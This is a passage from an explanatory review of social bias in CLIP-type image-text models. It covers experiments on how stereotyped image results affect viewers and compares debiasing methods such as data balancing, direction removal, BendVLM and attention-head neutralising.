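| Two women and two men | 0.22 | – | 0.17 |
| All four people go against the stereotype | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Stereotyped pictures did not raise the score. The study was large enough that more than a small increase after one short session is unlikely. Pictures that went against the stereotype lowered the score in Study 1, by 0.29 standard deviations compared with pictures of objects. In Study 2 the drop was 0.13 and not statistically significant, and in Study 3 the difference was slightly in the opposite direction. A simple average of the three results is a drop of about 0.11, with a margin of error of 0.12, so this effect may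 not exist.

Sim and colleagues also asked people directly whether they associated genius more with men, and the pictures made no difference to the answers.

These results are easier to reconcile with the others if viewers treat pictures as evidence. A page of women accountants is evidence about accountants, so people adjust their estimates, but it is only very indirect evidence about which gender produces more geniuses. In all these experiments, the clearest effects are on questions to which the pictures seem directly relevant, and they are much less relevant to a general attitude to women. The rise in implicit bias that Guilbeault and colleagues measured does not fit this explanation well, though their participants spent about 35 minutes on the task and had to choose each picture themselves.

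### Which pictures people choose

People also help decide which pictures others see. In another experiment, Kay and colleagues found that participants were more likely to choose a picture for the presentation if the gender of the person shown matched the majority in that occupation. They also gave higher ratings to pages that fitted the stereotype. A company that tunes its search tool to please users could therefore make the results more stereotyped without intending to.

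Warnings may not help much. *Stereotypes in artificial intelligence-generated content* describes five experiments with 2,994 American adults, who made fewer biased choices when they had fewer stereotyped AI pictures to choose from. Being aware of the problem did not by itself stop them from picking harmless stereotypes. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to notice gender bias in search results.

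### One viewing and many

Almost all these effects were measured in a single session, often with the final question asked right after the pictures. Researchers usually argue that the effects still matter because people see such pictures every day and small shifts add up. Kay and colleagues take this idea from cultivation theory, which holds that years of television shape what viewers believe about the world. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases* (2024), which includes three experiments with 1,800 people, makes the same argument about popular media.

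Whether small shifts add up depends on how quickly they fade. If each page moved an estimate 7% of the way towards what it showed, and nothing faded, ten pages would move it about halfway (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 0.52). If the effect were gone by the next morning, ten pages on ten different days would move the estimate no further than one page would. The three-day follow-up by Guilbeault and colleagues suggests that some effects last, but it covers only the implicit measure, their least reliable one.

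Before participants in Kay and colleagues' study saw any search results, the real percentage of women in each occupation explained 72% of the variance in their estimates. This is rough evidence that years of skewed pictures had not kept people from knowing roughly how many women work in each job. But estimates can track the real figures closely and still be slightly off in the same direction for every occupation, which is what cultivation theory would predict here.

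In the studies by Sim and colleagues, however, more frequent users of image generators expressed more sexist views. The generators may have influenced them, but these users could equally have held such views already. Following new users for a year would help to distinguish these explanations.

Nobody in these experiments gained or lost a real job. The participants were mostly Americans doing paid online tasks, and the researchers set the mix of pictures in every experiment except Guilbeault's. None of the pages came from a CLIP search, so the size of any effect from CLIP depends on how skewed its results are. Image generators can be far more skewed than Google. Sim and colleagues report that women are 20.3% of American software developers but only 2% of those that Stable Diffusion XL drew. But the formula from Kay's experiment would predict a shift of only 1.3 points per viewing from that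 18-point gap.

None of these experiments showed people an insulting label, such as "criminal" under a stranger's face, so the least is known about how the most offensive mistakes that auditors found in CLIP affect viewers.

### Whether a stereotype has to change anyone's mind

Labroots' *Google image search results can shift gender bias* quotes Sean Munson, who worked on the 2015 experiment, as saying that one needs to know whether stereotyping "actually shifts people's perceptions before you can say whether this is a problem". On this view, a skewed page that changes nobody's beliefs is inaccurate but harmless. This view is useful in practice because a company can't correct every disparity at once and could start with those that affect people most. Katzman and colleagues complain that researchers who measure unfairness in image tagging rarely connect it to a concrete harm. Fazelpour and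 Magnani also object to judging a system by its outputs alone, and the aspirational harm they describe is an effect on what people can imagine for themselves.

The opposing view is that a demeaning picture or label wrongs the people it depicts, regardless of its later effects. The strongest case for this view is the "gorillas" tag, which insulted the people in the photograph whether or not it persuaded anyone. Google would still have needed to apologize even if a survey had found no change in viewers' beliefs.

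Katzman and colleagues describe the harm as a loss of standing for a whole group, rather than something that happens to particular individuals. If they are right, surveying individuals is a poor way to detect it. But a group's standing depends largely on how people regard and treat its members, so the claim that a page of pictures lowers it is still a claim about how the pictures affect people.

The two sides are probably thinking of different cases. An insulting label is objectionable even without experimental evidence of its effects. A page of results showing 45% women for an occupation that is 50% women insults nobody, so the only plausible complaint is about its consequences, which seem very small for a single viewing. An all-male page for "doctor" falls in between, because a woman doctor could reasonably take offence at it even if every viewer knew that not all doctors are men.

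Judging biased results by their measured effects also requires moral judgement, because an effect is always relative to some alternative. In Sim and colleagues' first study, stereotyped pictures had no measurable effect on implicit bias compared with seeing no people. In Vlasceanu and Amodio's experiment, women lost about a quarter of the hypothetical jobs when the page was male-dominated rather than balanced. Someone has to decide which comparison is fair, and the public is divided. When Sim and colleagues asked participants what a generator should show, 44% wanted the real proportions in each occupation and 32% wanted equal numbers of women and men. Just 4% chose pictures that go against the stereotype, the only kind that lowered implicit bias in any of the three studies.

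## Attempts to remove the bias

Developers can try to reduce bias in a CLIP-type model by changing its training data, correcting its embeddings after training or altering parts of the network. These attempts also help show what influences the bias. If changing only one thing reduces the bias, that thing has some influence on it, although the bias may have started elsewhere.

### Balancing the training data

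The data audits could only correlate the words in captions with a model's associations. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing cause and effect by training more than 150 models, some on ordinary web data and some on the same data after balancing.

Their algorithm, M4, selects which image-text pairs to keep, subject to two conditions. Each group must make up a chosen share of the people, and each occupation must be equally common among the pictures of every group. Let s be 1 if a pair shows a woman and 0 if it shows a man, π the share of women that the developer wants, y 1 if the pair involves a given occupation and 0 otherwise, and q the chance of keeping the pair. M4 looks for values of q that bring both of these averages close to zero:

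mean of q(s − π)  and  mean of q(s − π)y

In the earlier example of 1,000 photographs, 85 photographs of women and 15 of men had "nurse" in their captions, while 365 of women and 535 of men did not. With π = 0.5, one solution is to keep 15 photographs of each gender with the word and 365 of each without it. "Nurse" then accompanies about 4% of the photographs of each gender, so an ideal model would associate it equally with both. On real web data, M4 had to discard only about 10% of the pairs.

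Alabdulmohsin and colleagues measured two kinds of bias in the trained models. For representation bias, they had each model choose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which have nothing to do with either. For association bias, they compared how strongly the model linked occupations with pictures of men and of women. Balancing reduced both biases, with little effect on how well the models recognised men and women.

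Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last in training. Balanced data largely corrected it even when they made up only the final 10% of training, and a final 10% of ordinary data brought it back. Association bias depended on how much of the whole training used balanced data, regardless of whether that came first or last. This is probably because a general tendency towards "man" is a single overall shift, which a little training can reverse, whereas the associations with pilots, nurses and plumbers each need their own correction. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on balanced pictures may therefore correct its representation bias but leave most of its association bias.

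Balancing occupations alone may also miss indirect links, such as one from pilots to men through cockpits and other machinery. The researchers asked a language model for objects that might create such links and also balanced the 42 it listed, including "briefcase" and "helmet". Compared with balancing occupations alone, this reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse, probably because M4 couldn't meet so many conditions at once.

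Balancing the data made models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching pictures with captions. Most of the pictures M4 discards show people, who hardly matter for ImageNet but appear in about 40% of COCO, which the researchers used to test matching. When they dropped pictures of people at random, they saw the same pattern, so matching got worse because the data had fewer people in it, not because of balancing itself.

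*CLIP the Bias* trained two SigLIP models on data filtered for quality, and balanced the data for one of them. Each model was given a picture of a man and a picture of a woman and had to choose which showed, for example, a nurse. For the most biased occupation, balancing reduced the gap between how often the model chose each gender from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on FairFace, and from 28.4 to 20.5 on a set of everyday photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly, from 77.0% to 77.5%, and the model also got better at matching images with captions.

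This is the best evidence that the pairing of words and people in the data causes part of the bias. It also suggests that a large part has other causes, or at least is not captured by this kind of counting. After balancing, the model still chose the favoured gender about 65% of the time on FairFace, compared with 69% before. Mislabelled pictures, occupations missing from the list and indirect links could all contribute.

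Google has since used the same filtering in SigLIP 2, a model that many chat systems build on. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report that one size of the original SigLIP matched 85.5% of random pictures better with "men" than with "women", compared with 57.3% for the SigLIP 2 model of the same size. However, SigLIP 2 was also trained with more multilingual data and several new objectives, so the improvement may not come from the filter alone. The filter also targets links between gender and occupation, but the paper gives no results for these. Its only other fairness results are for accuracy across incomes and world regions, where SigLIP 2 brought little or no benefit. Al Sahili and colleagues found that SigLIP 2 still has strong associations with crime, perhaps because nobody balanced crime words.

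### Removing a gender direction

Retraining a large model is expensive, so most researchers leave the model alone and edit its embeddings. The simplest method finds a direction g along which pictures or words for women and men differ, and removes the part of each embedding x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · g)g

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, the first for gender and the second for medicine. "Nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8) and the gender direction is (1, 0). Subtracting the part of "nurse" along that direction, (0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0, 1). A photograph of a woman at (0.5, 0.87) and one of a man at (−0.5, 0.87) had cosines of 0.99 and 0.39 with "nurse" before the change, and both have a cosine of 0.87 after it.

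Real embeddings have several hundred numbers, many of which correlate with gender. For example, a third number might represent long hair, averaging 0.2 in pictures of women and −0.2 in pictures of men, with a value of 0.3 for "nurse". Removing the first number wouldn't change the third, so pictures of women would still score higher with "nurse", by an average of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 before rescaling. A program could also still use the hair number to guess someone's gender.

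Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, concluded that two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings mostly hid it. The methods greatly reduced bias by its usual definition, but the distances between supposedly neutral words still reflected it. For example, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but still be close to other jobs that people associate with women.

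Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found much the same in CLIP in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*. They trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the embeddings of FairFace pictures, removed the direction it used, and repeated the process with a new classifier on what was left.

| Gender directions removed | Accuracy of a new classifier at reading gender |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% |
| 1 | 92.9% |
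| 5 | 67.7% |
| 10 | 59.3% |

Guessing would give about 50%. An existing method that replaces the 100 most gender-related of the 512 numbers with neutral values had even less effect, leaving accuracy at 94.0%. The attributes also overlap. Removing ten gender directions barely affected how well a classifier could predict race or age, but removing ten age directions lowered its accuracy on gender to 55.5%.

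These classifiers can only use linear differences, so a more flexible one might recover more information about the attribute. FairerCLIP, a method that *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) describes, tries to prevent this by training the embeddings to have no statistical dependence of any kind on the attribute. Complete independence is a questionable goal, because a model without any information about gender couldn't tell a mother from a father. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues reduced bias without removing that ability. Being able to read gender from the embeddings is a risk, because a later system could use it, but it is not yet a bias.

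### Corrections for particular queries

Other methods learn a correction from examples. One adds a few embeddings to the start of each search phrase and trains them until a second network can no longer predict people's gender from the similarity scores. Another, SANER, removes gender associations from phrases that don't mention gender, so "doctor" becomes neutral but "female doctor" keeps its meaning.

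*BendVLM* (2024) computes a new correction for every query. The direction that separates men from women among nurses may differ from the one that separates them among athletes, so the method looks for the direction relevant to the query and evens out the similarity scores across groups. This requires extra computation for each search.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on an OpenAI CLIP model by retrieving 1,000 FairFace pictures for each phrase and measuring the gender skew. The figures for direction removal and SANER come from earlier research with almost the same starting values.

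| Gender skew by type of phrase | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Learned prompts | 0.119 | 0.298 | 0.193 | 0.287 |
| Direction removal (text only) | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 | 0.520 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 | – |
| BendVLM | 0.108 | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.091 |

If half the pictures in the collection show women, a skew of 0.335 means one gender makes up about 70% of the results, and 0.102 means about 55%. BendVLM is the only method in the table with low skew on all four types. Direction removal worsened the results for occupations and stereotypes. A fixed direction computed from a few phrases can evidently push other phrases too far, or the wrong way.

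*Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) raises a related objection to any correction that treats all queries alike. A weak correction leaves bias in searches such as "a doctor", while a strong one distorts searches where gender is irrelevant. The paper's method uses reinforcement learning to decide whether to intervene on each query. Someone still has to define which queries are sensitive, and bias would remain in any they missed.

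### Correcting pictures and text together

Most of these methods edit only the text or only the pictures. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, argue that this misaligns the two and so makes CLIP worse at matching them. Their association tests also found a significant link between men and careers in the picture embeddings, but significant biases about gender and science and about race in the text embeddings.

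One method trains a small module to estimate the biased part of an embedding and subtract it. Training rewards the module for finding similar biases in a picture and its caption, for making "a male dancer" and "a female dancer" interchangeable, and for preserving the original matches. With one CLIP model, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.3% to 68.1%, whereas an earlier direction-removal method lowered it to 65.1%.

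The reduction in bias was large on some test pictures and small on others. The module in this table learned from FairFace.

| Skew in search results | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, FairFace | 0.218 | 0.080 |
| Gender, UTKFace | 0.114 | 0.040 |
| Gender, FACET | 0.478 | 0.446 |
| Race, FairFace | 0.528 | 0.353 |
| Age, FairFace | 0.657 | 0.608 |
| Age, FACET | 0.744 | 0.738 |

The repair also worked on UTKFace, another set of face photographs, although the module had not been trained on it. It removed about two thirds of the gender skew on both sets of faces but only 7% on FACET, which has photographs of whole people, often at work. The module had learned what gender looks like in a face, and FACET's pictures also contain clothes, tools and rooms that correlate with gender. The sets may differ in other ways that affect the skew, such as the number of women they include. Still, a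 search tool usually handles pictures more like FACET's, so a result on cropped faces alone probably overstates how well a repair will work in practice.

Age bias was much harder to correct than gender bias, even on FairFace. Reducing bias for one attribute doesn't guarantee reducing it for another. In Hamidieh and colleagues' searches, the model whose developers had tried to remove its gender bias had the most racial bias of the four models.

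### Inside the network

If a bias were confined to a few identifiable parts of the network, a developer could switch them off without changing the rest. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) looks for such parts in a large CLIP model trained on LAION-2B. The model's image encoder has 384 attention heads, small units that each gather information from certain patches of the image. The final embedding includes the sum of the heads' contributions, so researchers can measure what each head adds.

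Yasser and colleagues compared each attention head's average contribution for an occupation with the text embeddings of the occupation and of words such as "woman" or "elderly". They flagged heads that responded to one particular demographic word, then replaced each flagged head's output with its average over all pictures, so the output no longer varied from picture to picture. They tested this on 25,416 FACET pictures from 42 occupations.

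The researchers identified four attention heads linked to gender. They measured bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if men and women in the same occupation get the same mix of labels and 1 if their labels don't overlap at all. Neutralising the four heads lowered V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy by 0.4 points. Neutralising four random heads from the same layers left V at 0.381 on average.

The overall change is small, but the change for doctors is not.

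| Label given to doctors | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 13.4% | 29.6% | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Nurse | 78.2% | 55.3% | 39.4% | 36.7% |

A single head in the last layer accounted for most of this improvement. Yet the model still labeled more than half of the women doctors "nurse", and its accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points because it now called more of them doctors. Yasser and colleagues therefore present the method as a way to diagnose the bias rather than fix it.

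The comparison with random heads slightly favours the chosen ones, because the researchers tried 2,400 combinations of cut-offs for flagging heads and kept the one that reduced bias most on these same pictures without lowering accuracy. They did not select the random heads this way, and they acknowledge the risk of circularity. Repeating the test on new pictures would show how much of the effect is real.

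The same procedure failed for age. Neutralising the three heads it flagged lowered V only from 0.224 to 0.222, and CLIP still recognised 44.8% of older guards. Age bias may be spread across many heads, or the procedure may be poor at finding it. Neutralising the heads flagged for age also reduced gender bias almost as much as neutralising the gender heads did, mainly because both sets included the most important gender head.

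An and colleagues divided the network differently and got nearly the opposite result. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number, or feature, tends to correspond to something recognisable, such as an old face. They found the features that were active for at least 90% of the people in one group but not for other groups, set the strongest of these to zero and turned the list back into an embedding. The table gives the skew after switching off these features in the image encoder, and after switching off random ones for comparison.

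| Skew measured | Random features off | Matching features off |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.106 | 0.105 (gender features) |
| Age | 0.901 | 0.727 (age features) |
| Race | 0.576 | 0.435 (race features) |

Switching off the features for age and race made a clear difference, but switching off those for gender made practically none. Gender skew fell further (to 0.092) when age features were switched off than when gender features were. The two studies used different CLIP models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that gender bias is easy to locate and age bias is not.

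The gender result also shows a weakness in how researchers evaluate repairs. Without the autoencoder, the gender skew was 0.188. Rewriting the embeddings with the autoencoder lowered it to 0.106 with random features switched off and 0.105 with gender features switched off, so nearly all of the improvement came from the rewriting itself. The rewriting also lost so much information that accuracy on an easy test with ten kinds of object fell from 99.5% to 59.1%. A search engine that returned pictures at random would have hardly any skew, so a lower skew counts as a repair only if the search still works. An and colleagues avoided most of the damage by blending 60% of the rewritten embedding with 40% of the original, which kept accuracy at 97.5% and gave a skew of 0.139 with gender features off and 0.141 with random features off. Features in the text encoder were more specific to gender.

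### The image encoder or the text encoder

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) tested which of CLIP's two encoders, image or text, is more biased. They fine-tuned one encoder at a time on celebrity photographs that go against stereotypes of how men and women look, then measured the difference in how accurately the model recognised the gender of men and of women in pictures of people at work.

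In pictures with two people, Kavuri and colleagues reduced the gap from 0.30 to 0.17 by fine-tuning CLIP's text encoder alone, to 0.08 by fine-tuning the image encoder alone, and to 0.07 by fine-tuning both. They conclude that CLIP's image encoder is more biased than its text encoder. They found the reverse in PaliGemma 2, a Google model that writes captions.

The conclusion depends on the method. With training pictures selected in another way, fine-tuning the image encoder lowered the gap only to 0.27, and fine-tuning both encoders raised it to 0.34. A third method, which subtracted from the model whatever it had learned from stereotyped examples, also produced a small gap in some cases, but only because the model had stopped working. Applying this method to both encoders reduced accuracy on pictures of one person from 94% to 17%.

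An and colleagues also found that correcting the text encoder worked better in a smaller CLIP model, while correcting the image encoder worked better in a larger one. Correcting both usually gave a result between the two. CLIP compares a picture with a phrase, so changing how it represents either one can offset an association in the other.

### From one task to another

Zhao and colleagues tested five repairs on three tasks. The first column of the table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between groups in how often CLIP recognises an occupation. The second shows the gender skew in searches with neutral captions. The third shows how often the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, with each repair applied, drew the wrong gender when the prompt specified one.

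| Repair | Occupation gap | Search skew | Wrong gender drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 0.172 | 2.4% |
| Learned change to image embeddings (DeAR) | 10.4 | 0.139 | 44.6% |
| Learned prompts | 10.6 | 0.150 | 42.5% |
| Deleting 60 numbers (CLIP-clip) | 10.8 | 0.092 | 2.1% |
| Replacing 100 numbers (SFID) | 10.2 | 0.074 | 0.8% |
| Removing five directions | 9.9 | 0.070 | 0.8% |

The best debiasing method cut the search skew by 59% but the occupation gap by only 14%, and even that reduction is doubtful because each occupation figure is uncertain by almost a point. Balancing search results is easier because it only requires the right mix of people near the top, whereas recognising women's and men's occupations equally well requires the model to be right about each person. Much of what misleads the model may be people's clothes and surroundings.

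Two of the repairs made the generator useless for prompts that mention gender. With DeAR, it drew nearly everyone as the same gender, getting one gender wrong about 89% of the time and the other almost never. For neutral prompts such as "a person who works as a nurse", the more common gender made up 83% of an occupation's pictures without any repair and 79% after removing five directions. Even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 62%, because there were only ten pictures per occupation. *LightFair*, which retrained the text encoder specifically to reduce this imbalance, had reduced it much more.

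An and colleagues switched off gender features in chat models and measured the share of questions on which the answers differed significantly between pictures of men and women. In LLaVA-1.5, the share fell from 62% to 50% with no loss on a general test. In InternVL2, such differences fell by 40 to 50%, but average performance on general tests dropped by 4 to 10 points. Ramos and colleagues had found no clear link between a CLIP model's bias and that of the chat model built on it, but they trained a connector after choosing the encoder. An and colleagues edited finished chat models, so no later training could undo the change.

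### Whether anyone is better off

All these results come from stored pictures and benchmark questions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues state that they studied their models in isolation, not as part of a larger system, and they conclude that balancing is not enough to make systems built on the models fair. Nobody seems to have studied what happens to people when a recruiter, an editor or a moderator switches from an ordinary CLIP-type model to a debiased one.

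Suppose a repair raises women's share of the results for an occupation from 30% to 45%, about what BendVLM achieved on a typical skewed phrase. The formula that Kay and colleagues fitted in their experiments on viewers suggests that seeing the new results once would raise a viewer's estimate of women's share of the job by about one percentage point. The effect on who gets an interview could be larger if the tool ranks the applicants themselves, because the recruiter would then see more of the women who applied.

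A company could run a trial fairly easily by randomly giving half its recruiters the repaired search and half the original, then comparing whom they contacted, how qualified those people were, and how often recruiters gave up on the search. The company should also check whether the repair made results worse for any group. Yasser and colleagues found that a repair that helped women doctors also caused the model to mislabel some nurses it had previously labeled correctly, which an average over all occupations would have hidden.

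### Uses to refuse

Removing bias makes sense only if the task has a right answer, or at least a fair one. A photograph of a woman doctor may show a stethoscope or a name badge, so a better model could label her correctly. A portrait contains no evidence that somebody is a criminal or an immigrant, so balancing the data could at best make the model apply these labels more evenly across groups. It is more sensible to refuse such requests. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues write that "fairness cannot be reduced to statistical metrics", and developers who use their algorithm must decide which associations are acceptable.

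It is difficult to make a model refuse sensitive labels. CLIP has no built-in way to decline, and anyone can download an open model and write any label. Lists of forbidden words have gaps. Even the steerable encoder that researchers trained to abstain failed to abstain on more than a third of the sensitive words it had not seen in training. Banning words would also hinder legitimate work, such as an auditor's test for insulting labels or a film archive's search for scenes with a thief.

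It is therefore better to refuse certain uses of a model than to block certain words. A supplier can refuse to sell a tool that picks out likely shoplifters by their appearance, and a shop can refuse to buy one. A repaired model might be less biased than security guards, but guards who relied on it would still be searching people for no reason. Detecting an act, such as somebody slipping a bottle into a coat, is different because the model can be right or wrong about what the footage shows, so unequal error rates are worth fixing.
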